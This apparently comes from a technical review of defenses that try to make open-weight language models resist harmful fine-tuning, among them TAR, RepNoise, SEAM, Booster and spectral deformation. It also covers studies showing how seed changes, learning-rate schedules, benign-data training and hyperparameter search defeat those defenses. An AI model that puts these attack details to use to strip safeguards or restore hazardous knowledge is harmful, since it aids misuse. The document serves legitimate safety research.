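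All the simulated biosecurity attacks changed every weight, used the same optimizer and had one of two learning rates. The test attacks varied more, but only two used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added parameters. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that TAR's protection was uneven against parameter-efficient fine-tuning and against some learning rates it had not trained on. The paper concludes that TAR is sensitive to the choice of simulated attacks, but predicts that later work could easily fix this.

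TAR's results gave some reason for optimism. One class of attack, which alternates between training on harmless and hazardous texts, had raised accuracy to 58.7% on a version of TAR that never simulated it. Adding a 64-update attack of this class to the training lowered that figure to 29.7% after 500 updates, and average accuracy over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. But the experiment also shows that the protection depended heavily on the defender anticipating the attack.

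TAR can resist attacks longer than those simulated in training. The simulated attacks stopped at 64 updates, but in one biosecurity test the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for 1,000 updates. A loss of 7 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 1,100 for the correct next word. Training against longer attacks kept the loss high for longer. However, a correction to the paper reports that other researchers found the results at 1,000 updates depended on the order of the attacker's examples. TAR's developers confirmed this and traced the problem to a software fault that had made the test attacks reuse orders from training. With the fault corrected, protection was still consistent up to 500 updates in nearly all the attacks, but it varied after that.

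### Resistance in a model that still has the knowledge

The developers also trained TAR with each of its two stages left out in turn, which helps show whether TAR removes hazardous knowledge. The table gives accuracy on the biosecurity questions.

| | Before attacks | Average after attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial safeguard only | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Simulated attacks only | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both (TAR) | 28.1 | 35.2 |

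The initial safeguard accounts for the low score at release, but fine-tuning largely reverses it. The model trained only on simulated attacks still answered 47.3% of the questions correctly before anyone attacked it, far above chance, so it had some of the knowledge. Fine-tuning on mostly hazardous texts then lowered its accuracy to 35.5%.

A model can therefore have low accuracy after an attack without ever having lost the knowledge. The full TAR model's accuracy after the attack is almost the same, at 35.2%, and the simplest explanation is that its resistance also comes mainly from disrupted training. The figures do not rule out that the two stages together erase something that neither erases alone.

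The disruption also affects ordinary knowledge. When TAR kept accuracy on hazardous questions low after an attack, accuracy on ordinary questions was low too. TAR's developers regard this as the attacker's problem, but they warn that harmless users could damage their own models if hazardous material got into their fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on data without such material seems to be safe. Training two TAR models on economics texts improved their accuracy on economics questions by 4 to 5 points and barely changed their accuracy on hazardous ones.

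### Making harmful training destructive

What appears as a side effect in TAR is the purpose of self-destruction defenses. They are meant to ensure that an attacker who trains a model toward harmful behavior also ruins its general ability. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, do this with a method called SEAM. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient of the loss on benign ones. SEAM trains the model to minimize

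L_sd = cos(g_a, g_b)

which is lowest, at −1, when the gradients point in opposite directions. An attacker's update moves the weights by −ηg_a. For a small learning rate η, the benign loss L_b then changes by approximately

L_b(θ − ηg_a) − L_b(θ) ≈ −η g_a · g_b = −η ‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖ cos(g_a, g_b)

If the cosine is negative, the change is positive, so every step toward harm makes the model worse at ordinary text.

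A few such steps might do little damage, so SEAM adds an unlearning term that raises the harmful loss, much like the ascent term in RepNoise. The attacker then starts further from the harmful behavior and has to take a larger number of damaging steps to reach it. A third term trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Without this term, the model lost nearly all its general ability before any attack.

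Minimizing the cosine exactly would require second derivatives, as in TAR. SEAM avoids them by measuring how each gradient changes when the weights move a small distance ε. Wang and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate is at most

(ε/2) (L_a/‖g_a‖ + L_b′/‖g_b‖) + O(ε²)

where L_a and L_b′ bound how fast the curvature of the harmful and benign losses changes nearby. This theorem concerns the defender's training: with a small ε, the updates follow the intended loss closely. It places no limit on what an attacker can do to the finished model.

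The evidence for protection comes from experiments. The main attacks on Llama-2-7b used 1,000 harmful examples and 250 updates at five learning rates. In the table, harmfulness is a classifier's average score on a scale from 0 to 100, and ability is average accuracy on four general benchmarks. Results after attacks are averages over 20 runs.

| Learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
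|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 |
| Lowest | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 2.5 times | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 4 times | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 5 times | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 10 times | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The SEAM model kept refusing under weak attacks but produced strings of disconnected words under strong ones. When Wang and colleagues removed the cosine term, the model's general ability hardly fell under attack, so this term seems to cause the collapse. Harmless fine-tuning still worked about as well on the SEAM model as on the undefended model.

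Results on other models were less clear. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if harmfulness exceeds 10 while ability stays above 30. They report that no attack in their main comparison compromised Llama-2-7b by this standard, but one attack compromised their 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model (harmfulness 12.6, ability 35.5) and one compromised the 3-billion-parameter version (17.5 and 40.4). Both models were still far less harmful than undefended ones under the same attack, but had lost a good deal of ability.

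### A different kind of obstacle

RepNoise and TAR are meant to increase the distance to harmful behavior. SEAM's cosine term is meant to make the model stop working when it is fine-tuned toward that behavior. As defined earlier, an attack succeeds only if the model's ordinary ability stays above some floor, so self-destruction could protect a model even if very few updates were enough to lower the harmful loss. It also does not require removing the harmful knowledge. SEAM's unlearning term does increase the distance, so SEAM combines both approaches.

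An attacker who cares about both the harmful and the benign loss may avoid the trap's damage, because some small step lowers both losses unless their gradients are exactly opposite. Suppose that the harmful-loss gradient g_a and the benign-loss gradient g_b both have length 1 and their cosine is −0.5. A small step of length η along −g_a lowers the harmful loss by η and raises the benign loss by 0.5η. A step of the same length along −(g_a + g_b) lowers both by 0.5η.

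Wang and colleagues tested attacks of this type. When they gave the benign loss up to a fifth of the weight of the harmful loss, the SEAM model's harmfulness rose only to 9.4, with ability at 44.6, while the undefended model's harmfulness was 65.7. When they mixed harmful examples into mostly benign data, harmfulness reached at most 9.5 and ability hardly fell, so self-destruction cannot explain the low harmfulness in that test. The distance added by the unlearning term is a more likely reason, in which case the result could depend on how long the attacker trains. Wang and colleagues did not test stronger attacks that aim to preserve ability, which they leave to future research.

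### Four templates and their attackers

TAR and SEAM both depend on assumptions about what the attacker will do, and Zloczower and colleagues argue that the same is true of the whole field. The current version of their paper, first submitted in May 2026, surveys fifteen defenses and sorts them by strategy. Twelve use *anchoring*, which is meant to stop harmful training from making progress, and three use self-destruction. TAR counts as anchoring, although its effect on ordinary ability after an attack suggests that the two categories overlap.

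They also identify four templates for the loss that a defender minimizes, each with its own limited model of the attacker.

| Template | What the defender trains for | Attacker in the model | Defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robust neighborhood | Safe behavior under small shifts in activations or weights | Causes only shifts of a limited size or form | 6 |
| 2. Disrupted representations | Noise-like or random activations on harmful text | Relies on the harmful representations present in the released weights | 1 |
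| 3. Simulated attack | A safe or useless model after a short attack | Runs a set number of updates with a chosen loss and optimizer | 5 |
| 4. Coupled objectives | Damage to ordinary ability when harmful loss falls | Follows the harmful gradient | 2 |

The fifteenth defense, KT-IPA, combines templates 2 and 3.

Vaccine is typical of template 1. It adds disturbances of limited size to the model's activations during safety training, so that the model learns to stay safe when fine-tuning shifts them. RepNoise belongs to template 2. Template 3 includes TAR, which simulates 64 updates, and Booster, which simulates one harmful update and penalizes the resulting drop in harmful loss. CTRAP also simulates one harmful update, but it trains the resulting model to repeat a fixed error word in ordinary conversation, which makes it a self-destruction defense.

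SEAM and SDD make up template 4. SDD trains the model to respond to harmful prompts with fluent, high-quality text about something else. An attacker who later trains the model to answer those prompts has to undo this training, which is supposed to damage the model's general ability to follow instructions.

### Does protection end where the model of the attacker ends?

Zloczower and colleagues argue that each defense protects only against the attacker in its template, and that a real attacker can go beyond that template. Some premises of this argument are much better supported than others.

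The loss function of each of the fifteen defenses enforces safety during training only in a limited region: within a set radius, at the released weights, along a short simulated attack, or in one direction. Nothing enforces the protection after release.

A defense can generalize beyond the attacks simulated in its training. TAR simulated 64 updates and was usually still effective after 500. How far a defense generalizes has to be tested, and can't be determined from any of the fifteen loss functions.

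The argument also requires that some weights outside the region be both harmful and useful. Such weights certainly exist for the models in these tests, since fine-tuning the undefended Llama-2-7b made it highly harmful and left its ability almost unchanged, and the resulting model is in the same weight space as the defended one.

The weakest premise is that an attacker who starts from the defended weights can leave the protected region with a practical amount of training. Zloczower and colleagues argue reasonably that defenders have to preserve ordinary ability, so the model must still respond to training on ordinary text, and an attacker can use that training to leave the region without breaking the model. They also note that no defense has been proven to block every route, but this does not show that any route is short enough to be practical. A defense whose protected region took a million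 updates to leave would still be very useful, even though it would be local in their sense.

They also overstate one point when they say that every template assumes an attacker who minimizes only harmful loss. Two of the six simulated biosecurity attackers in TAR trained on harmless text before hazardous text, and leaving out this class of attack made TAR noticeably weaker. The objection that such attacks are still short and few remains.

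The 72 prolonged attacks by Zloczower and colleagues test the argument from the templates on six of the fifteen defenses, with examples of templates 1, 3 and 4. They do not cover TAR, SEAM or RepNoise, so for these three the argument is a reason for suspicion that needs separate tests.

Zloczower and colleagues conjecture that an adaptive attacker can unlock any harmful capability that a released model still contains. If so, only removing the capability could give lasting protection. The conjecture is difficult to test because researchers often infer that a model still contained a capability from the fact that an attack restored it. By that reasoning, no attack could refute the conjecture, since any success would confirm it and any failure could be explained by the capability's absence. A fair test needs independent evidence that the model contained the capability before the attack, such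 as the 47.3% that the partly trained TAR model scored without one.

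## What happens when the fine-tuning attack is varied or prolonged

Failed attacks also misled researchers working on image classifiers, several years before the defenses described above. A change too small for people to notice can often make a classifier mislabel an image. The usual search for such a change resembles training, except that it adjusts the image instead of the weights. The attacker calculates how the loss on the correct label depends on each pixel (the gradient), shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. A defense can stop this search by making the classifier label all nearby images correctly. It can also stop the search by making the gradient unreliable, even though changes that cause mislabeling still exist. Researchers call this *gradient masking*.

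Suppose a defense rounds the brightness of each pixel to the nearest tenth before the classifier sees it. A pixel at 0.62 becomes 0.6, and so does a pixel at 0.621. A tiny change therefore has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and gives an attacker no direction to follow. But a pixel at 0.66 becomes 0.7, so larger changes can still affect the output. The attacker can find them by leaving out the rounding step when calculating the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still points in a useful direction.

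Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, using only the capabilities that each defense's paper had assumed an attacker would have.

Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, was an exception. Athalye and colleagues found no masking there, and a classifier trained this way still labeled 47% of images correctly under attack, though it was much less robust to types of change not included in its training. TAR applies the same principle to weights instead of pixels, so whether it masks anything has to be tested and can't be inferred from the failure of the other image defenses.

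### A test for fine-tuning defenses

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of gradient masking, which have rough counterparts in fine-tuning.

| Warning sign in image classifiers | Counterpart in fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| An attack that does not use gradients beats one that does | Training on unrelated data restores the behavior more reliably than training on harmful data |
| Random search finds changes that the gradient search misses | Repeating an attack with a new random seed turns failure into success |
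| Attacks fail even with no limit on how far the image may change | Long training fails on the defended model but succeeds on a model that never had the behavior |
| A looser limit does not raise the success rate | More updates do not make the model more harmful |

The RepNoise model showed one of these signs in the control experiment described earlier, where it failed to learn what a random network learned from the same examples.

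The signs suggest testing a fixed defended model with longer attacks and with variations that should hardly matter, and running every version on the undefended model as well. If a defense has increased the number of updates, d(A), that every attack needs to recover the behavior, small variations should change d(A) little. If d(A) varies widely between nearly identical procedures, the defense has probably just made some of them run badly.

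The comparison with image classifiers is limited. Tests on those classifiers check whether a harmful change exists within the permitted range, but harmful weights certainly exist for a fine-tuned model, so a fine-tuning test can only show how hard they are to reach.

### Repeating the original tests of RepNoise and TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of test to the released RepNoise model and TAR's biosecurity models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used only fine-tuning, which both defenses were supposed to withstand, and most of their attacks were close to the original ones.

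**Random seed.** The original RepNoise tests presented the attacker's examples in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues used the same model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of the new runs. But at two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7b-chat after the same attack.

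They also ran three of TAR's own attacks five times each. TAR's developers had reported that two failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the hazardous biology questions to about 45%. In the new runs, each attack raised accuracy above 60% at least once, close to the model's accuracy before TAR. The software fault described earlier had hidden this variation between runs.

When Qi and colleagues replaced RepNoise's custom training program with one from a widely used public library, the attacks became more consistent and left the RepNoise model as harmful as the undefended one. They also found two errors in the original code. It trained the attacker's model partly on padding, the meaningless filler that makes texts equally long, and 75% of the test questions also appeared in the attacker's training data. Training on padding probably weakened the attack. The effect of the repeated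 questions is less clear, because the defense had trained on the same questions.

Some of RepNoise's apparent strength may therefore have come from a weakness in the attack. Fine-tuning that partly trains the model to predict padding is a weak attack on any model, whether or not the defense masks gradients.

TAR provides the closest parallel to gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues list exploding gradients among the causes of masking in image classifiers. In the original attacks on TAR, the first few updates had extremely large gradients and the attacker's loss jumped. Qi and colleagues suspect that these updates damaged the model, so that later training achieved little. With a learning-rate schedule that avoided most of the jump, the loss fell smoothly and accuracy recovered in every run.

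The first released version of TAR scored about 25% on the biology questions, which is what guessing would give. The standard test presents each question as plain text and compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. Qi and colleagues instead used the model's usual chat format and let it answer in its own words. Both human readers and another language model extracted the chosen options, and accuracy was more than 45%.

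Because this result involved no training, it shows that this version of TAR still had a good part of the knowledge before anyone attacked it. The second version did not improve in the chat format, but it had become so cautious that it responded badly to harmless biology questions.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models defended with RepNoise and TAR on texts without the harmful material. For RepNoise, they tried two sets of just 100 harmless examples, one that taught the model an obedient persona and one of ordinary instructions and answers. The model largely lost its protection. For TAR, they used the texts that its developers had chosen as knowledge to keep. Accuracy on the hazardous questions largely recovered, even though some of the original attacks with hazardous texts had failed.

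Qi and colleagues argue that if a model had really lost its knowledge of a subject, training on data without any information about that subject should not bring it back. This argument is stronger for TAR than for RepNoise. A hundred harmless examples may have made the RepNoise model willing to answer again, and a willing model can answer many harmful questions from general knowledge. It is harder to explain how the TAR model could have learned hazardous biology from texts selected to exclude it, though general biology might help with some of the questions.

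Qi and colleagues report that TAR still made some attacks less reliable, and they allow that both defenses may force an attacker to put in more effort in some cases. But the original tests gave a false impression of how much effort the easiest attack takes.

### Searching for the worst case

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) replaced hand-picked variations with an automated search. It tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks. Six of these fine-tune the model on harmful data, two on harmless data, and one alters its internal vectors without changing any weights. The search tried 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack.

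The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when an answer complies with the request and is specific and convincing. From each search, Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful model that had lost no more than 10% of its earlier score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B got only 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, down from 59%.

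Even with the cap, worst-case harmfulness was above 0.74 for all 21 models. Five of these were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defense, including circuit breakers and TAR. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. A few early tests on undefended models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so the weakness does not seem to be limited to small models.

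TAR lowered the worst-case score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to about 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format account for about 8 percentage points of this 27-point gap, and wrong answers account for the rest.

Since the cap is relative, an attacked TAR model had to score only about 0.16 to count as still useful. An attacker would get a model that complies but is poor at most things. This low ability may explain part of the gain in safety, because vague or confused answers also lower the harmfulness score. The loss of ability might deter an attacker, but it also affects everyone else who downloads the model.

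Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, found the same weakness with a different measure. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 updates, tested them every 100, and combined the results as follows:

score at update t = (1 − accuracy on hazardous questions) × accuracy on ordinary questions

Over the whole attack, this score averaged about 0.15 for TAR, the lowest of the eleven, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. TAR's average accuracy on the hazardous questions was about 8%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model must often have failed to produce a usable answer. Its high safety score is therefore a poor measure of how much hazardous knowledge it had.

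Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defenses themselves, each on three models, using the settings recommended in the original papers. On two of these models, Booster, SDD and two other defenses left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered this average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Two defenses, including a version of Vaccine, removed most of the Llama models' ability on MMLU-Pro but did not prevent harmful behavior from returning.

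Booster did much better against a weakened attack, which had at most 64 updates and harmful content in 2% of the examples. When Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings against this attack, the harmfulness score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, though only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Tuning a version of TAR lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, these defended models all still scored at least 0.82.

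The weakened attack, which mixes a small share of harmful text into an otherwise harmless dataset, is realistic. It could happen by accident, or someone could use it to misuse a company's fine-tuning service, where the company controls the training. Several of these defenses were originally designed with such an attacker in mind. Booster's result on Qwen3-8B is very good in this setting, but it does not carry over to someone who has the weights and can train on harmful data alone.

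### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of the attack, to rule out a cleverer attacker as the explanation for the result. They applied six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four chat models. They then fine-tuned each defended model on the same 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes through the data, or 3,375 updates. At 21 points in each run, they measured general ability and harmfulness, using the same 0-to-1 harmfulness scale as *TAMPERBENCH*. They also ran the same attacks on the undefended models.

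In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the defenses made practically no difference by the end of training. The six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

Even a very small rise counts as "more harmful than at release", and the smallest was 0.022. The average is therefore more informative than the fact that harmfulness rose in all 72 runs. Each run also used only one random seed, which is a limitation because seeds changed the results for RepNoise and TAR so much. Still, chance is not a plausible explanation for the overall pattern, given that all 72 runs showed a rise.

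In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, after about as much training as the undefended model needed. The defenses seem to have added little delay in most cases, so prolonging the attack was often unnecessary.

The exceptions look quite different from one another. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate, including Vaccine on Llama-2, which clearly failed.

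| Defense and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | never above 0.069 | fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

CTRAP is a self-destruction defense, and the attack on Zephyr did reduce the model's ability. Its score fell by about 13% of its earlier value, slightly more than the 10% loss that Hossain and colleagues allow on their own test. Many attackers would probably accept that loss. With VAA on Qwen3, the loss was so large that the model ended up close to guessing. That attack failed in practice, because the resulting model was somewhat harmful but could do very little.

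VAA, which trains a model to stay safe when its weights shift slightly, withstood the attack on Zephyr at all three learning rates, the best result for any defense in the study. But the defense lowered Zephyr's ability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack began. Zloczower and colleagues say they cannot tell whether VAA would withstand an even longer attack.

Thousands of updates on harmful answers should teach a model to comply even if it never could before, as they did with the random network in the RepNoise experiment. When they fail, the training itself may be going wrong, and another seed or schedule might succeed quickly. Zloczower and colleagues varied neither, so VAA's apparent success on Zephyr may be real or a case of masking.

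For RepNoise, circuit breakers and TAR, which the 72 runs do not include, the most direct measurements come from a different study.

### Counting the updates

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous biology and recorded how many updates each needed to exceed 60% accuracy on the biology questions. They stopped after about 510 updates. The columns give learning rates as multiples of the lowest, and each entry is an average over three random seeds.

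| | Accuracy at start | Lowest rate | 5 times | 8 times | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 0.325 | not reached (0.468) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.251 | 300 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 23 |
| TAR | 0.290 | not reached (0.307) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| Undefended | 0.482 | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

The number of updates needed for relearning with RepNoise depends heavily on the learning rate, as it did with TAR in the earlier example. At the lowest rate, relearning takes at least five times as many updates with RepNoise as it does in the undefended model. At five times that rate, it takes 40 updates with RepNoise and 30 in the undefended model.

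The smallest number in each row is an upper limit on D, the number of updates in the shortest successful attack: 30 for RepNoise, 23 for circuit breakers, 66 for TAR and 10 for the undefended model. So RepNoise added at most about 20 updates to the shortest attack in the table, circuit breakers about 13 and TAR about 56.

TAR took more than six times as many updates as the undefended model to pass 60% (66 against 10), but this ratio is less reliable than it looks. The counts are consistent with a test every ten updates, so the undefended model may have passed 60% well before the tenth. It also started at 48.2%, so it had far fewer percentage points to gain. The defenses might look worse if the comparison used the number of updates each model took to gain the same number of percentage points.

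The table also reports a harsher test than some of the defenses were built for. RepNoise was designed mainly to keep a model from answering harmful questions, but this experiment measures knowledge of biology. Circuit breakers were never meant to withstand retraining.

### Is delay worth having?

Someone could accept all of these results and still defend the methods, because almost no safeguard lasts forever, and one that delays an attacker may be worth having even if it removes no unsafe behavior. Dahlgren and Muhamed argue that a model which stays safe for 400 updates is substantially more resistant than one that fails after 50, even if both end up equally harmful. People value burglary-resistant safes even though, as Qi and colleagues mention, a common rating certifies only that an expert with ordinary burglary tools needs more than 15 minutes to break in.

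The argument is strongest when nobody is trying to remove the defense. Rosati and colleagues distinguish accidental misuse from deliberate attacks, and consider slower training useful against accidental misuse. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records may never run enough updates, or include enough harmful text, to remove even a modest defense. *TAMPERBENCH* offers some support for this. After fine-tuning on harmless data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35, compared with 0.26 for a version with CRL, a variant of circuit breakers. Under malicious attacks, both scored 0.85.

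An unreliable attack also takes more work, because the attacker may have to repeat it. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p runs on average, or five runs for an attack that works one time in five. This effect is visible in averages over seeds but not in a report of only the worst run. However, Qi and colleagues found versions of the attack that worked reliably, and an attacker who finds one no longer has to repeat the attack.

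Only the relearning table directly measures how long a defense delays the return of unsafe behavior, and the delay there was a few dozen updates at the attacker's best learning rate. In most of the 72 prolonged runs, harmfulness rose after about as much training as it did without a defense. Dahlgren and Muhamed measured every 100 updates, which is too coarse to detect a delay of a few dozen. According to the review by Casper and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues cite, developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of updates, but outside testers have confirmed several hundred at best.

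Casper and colleagues' cost estimate works out to roughly one cent per update. At that price, TAR's 56 additional updates would cost an attacker less than a dollar, and several hundred updates would cost a few dollars. Finding a good procedure costs more than running it, but a search over 40 combinations of settings with 500 updates each would take 20,000 updates, or about 200 dollars. These are rough figures for small models, and each update would cost more on a larger model, but the defenses would have to improve enormously to make these attacks expensive.

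A fine-tuning defense also differs from a safe in one respect. Fifteen minutes of resistance is useful in a safe because an alarm goes off and a guard arrives. No alarm or guard interrupts someone who has downloaded a model's weights, so they can keep trying for months. Once one attacker succeeds, they can publish the altered weights, and everyone else avoids the delay.

Slowing down fine-tuning does not help against attacks that require no training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) shows that such attacks can also defeat fine-tuning defenses.

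Newer defenses may delay attacks for longer. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), for example, scales up the attacks that the defender simulates, but none of the studies above covers it. Delays would have to be much longer to deter a determined attacker on their own, since at one cent per update, an attack would need a million updates to cost 10,000 dollars.

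## How a model can be harder to fine-tune while behaving exactly the same

Two models can give the same output for every input and still need very different amounts of training to change, because they divide the same calculation among their weights differently. A defender can use this to make a model much harder to fine-tune without altering its knowledge or behavior. This is the clearest case of a defense that increases the measured distance to unsafe behavior without removing it.

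### How many updates are enough

Rosati and colleagues' 2026 work on convergence rates starts from the classical guarantee for gradient descent. The attacker's loss f has curvature L, the fastest rate at which its gradient can change as the weights move. The best learning rate is 1/L, and training diverges above 2/L.

At the best rate, each update lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/2L. The loss can only fall as far as its minimum, so the gradient can't stay large forever. It follows that the gradient's length drops to ε or below within

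k = (L · ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖ / ε)²

updates, where θ₀ stands for the released weights and θ\* for the point that training approaches. Doubling either the curvature or the distance quadruples this number. More sophisticated methods depend less on curvature. For the best method that uses only gradients, on a bowl-shaped loss, the corresponding number grows with the square root of L.

Rosati and colleagues derive three ways to slow an attacker. The first is to put the model in a bad minimum, where the harmful loss is high but every small step raises it. Such minima seem to be rare in large networks, finding one is computationally intractable, and random noise in training can move the model out of it. The second is to increase the weight distance to harmful solutions. They think this is unpromising because that distance tends to be short and earlier attempts to maximize it failed, although some unlearning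 experiments suggest that increasing it can help. The third, which they pursue, is to increase curvature.

The formula gives a number of updates that is always enough for the attacker, but it does not show that fewer will fail. Nguyen, Le and colleagues make a similar objection in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) to defenses that rely on the condition number, the ratio of a loss's largest curvature to its smallest. They argue that a high ratio is necessary for slow training but not sufficient, because the harmful loss can still fall quickly if it is steep around the released weights. They also derive a lower limit on the loss that remains after a given number of updates, which is closer to what a defender needs. This limit is high when the condition number is large and the gradients are small. However, the proof assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction, and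 the loss of a language model does not.

### An example with three weights

Suppose a model has three weights, a, b and c, and its behavior depends only on the product ab and on c. An attacker wants to minimize

f = ½(ab − 1)² + ½(c − 1)²

The first term stands for an ordinary task, which the model already does perfectly because ab = 1. The second stands for a harmful behavior that the model will have once c, which is 0 at release, reaches 1.

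In one version of the model, a = b = 1. When ab = 1, the largest curvature involving a and b is a² + b², which is 2 here, and the curvature along c is 1. So L is 2 and the learning rate is ½. Each update halves the distance from c to its target, so after 7 updates the distance is 1/128 of its starting value, which is less than 1%.

In the other version, a = 100 and b = 0.01. The product is still 1 and c is still 0, so the model behaves identically and c is just as far from its target. But a² + b² is now about 10,000, so the learning rate has to be about 0.0001. Each update removes only one ten-thousandth of the remaining distance, so c takes about 46,000 updates to get within 1% of its target.

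| | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 100, b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Product ab | 1 | 1 |
| Loss at release | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Curvature L | 2 | about 10,000 |
| Learning rate 1/L | 0.5 | about 0.0001 |
| Updates until c is within 1% of its target | 7 | about 46,000 |
| Updates that the general formula guarantees are enough | 40,000 | about 1,000,000,000,000 |

The last row shows how loose the guarantee can be. Higher curvature does slow training here, as the guarantee implies, but the guarantee is a poor estimate of how long training takes.

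The attacker can't keep the learning rate at ½ in the second version. At that rate, a and b would stay fixed if ab were exactly 1, but each update multiplies any error in ab by about 5,000, so a rounding error of one billionth grows to more than 100 in three updates. The model learns the harmful behavior as quickly as expected, but it can no longer do its ordinary task.

An attacker who notices the imbalance and undoes the rescaling needs only 7 updates again. The figure of 46,000 applies to one training procedure and one way of writing the function. Weight distance is no more informative. The two versions are about 99 apart even though they compute the same function, and the nearest harmful solution is only 1 away from either.

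### Spectral deformation

Language models store most of their weights in matrices. Each matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Rosati and colleagues prove a lower limit on a network's curvature that rises with the largest singular value of certain weight matrices. The limit also depends on how well neighboring matrices line up, and can be close to zero if they line up badly.

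Their defense, spectral deformation (SpecDef), multiplies the largest singular values of a few selected layers by a factor α. It also inserts a new layer next to each of them to shrink the same directions by the same factor. As with a = 100 and b = 0.01 in the example, the two changes cancel, so the outputs stay the same apart from rounding errors, but the curvature rises. SpecDef needs no training or harmful data, and applying it to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds.

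Even when α was one billion, scores on four benchmarks of general ability changed by at most one point. Accuracy on the hazardous biology questions did not change, as expected, since the method does not alter the function the model computes.

The effect on fine-tuning was large. Rosati and colleagues trained models on the hazardous biology questions until accuracy passed 60% or the model collapsed. They count a model as collapsed when its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, doubles. The table shows averages over three runs with α set to 10,000 in five layers.

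| Model and learning rate | Without SpecDef | With SpecDef |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned Llama-3.1-8B, lowest rate | 61.6% after 120 updates | collapse after 13 updates, at 20.4% |
| Unlearned Llama-3.1-8B, 5 times | 64.4% after 33 updates | collapse after 10 updates, at 22.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, lowest rate | 60.7% after 93 updates | collapse after 16 updates, at 24.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 5 times | 61.7% after 26 updates | collapse after 10 updates, at 21.6% |

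The last two rows are for a model that had not undergone unlearning. It answered about 51% of the hazardous questions correctly before SpecDef, and SpecDef did not change its answers, so anyone could still get the knowledge by asking. Yet the model resisted fine-tuning about as well as the unlearned one, so resistance of this kind is not evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

The theory predicts slow training, but in the experiments the model collapses. Rosati and colleagues reasonably count a collapse as a success for the defense. They argue that the attacker has no usable learning rate left, because ordinary rates break the model and much lower ones make updates too small to have an effect. But they tested only rates at which the undefended model learns, so the results do not show how many updates an attacker would need at a far lower rate. They did observe slow convergence in very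 small networks, where the number of updates rose as they increased the singular values from 1 to 50.

SpecDef also worked on models trained to answer harmful requests when α was large enough. With α at one million, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 10 updates at all five learning rates. Under parameter-efficient fine-tuning, gpt-oss-20b collapsed at every learning rate with α at 10,000, but not reliably at 1,000. In some tests on an image generator, the attacked model produced only black images.

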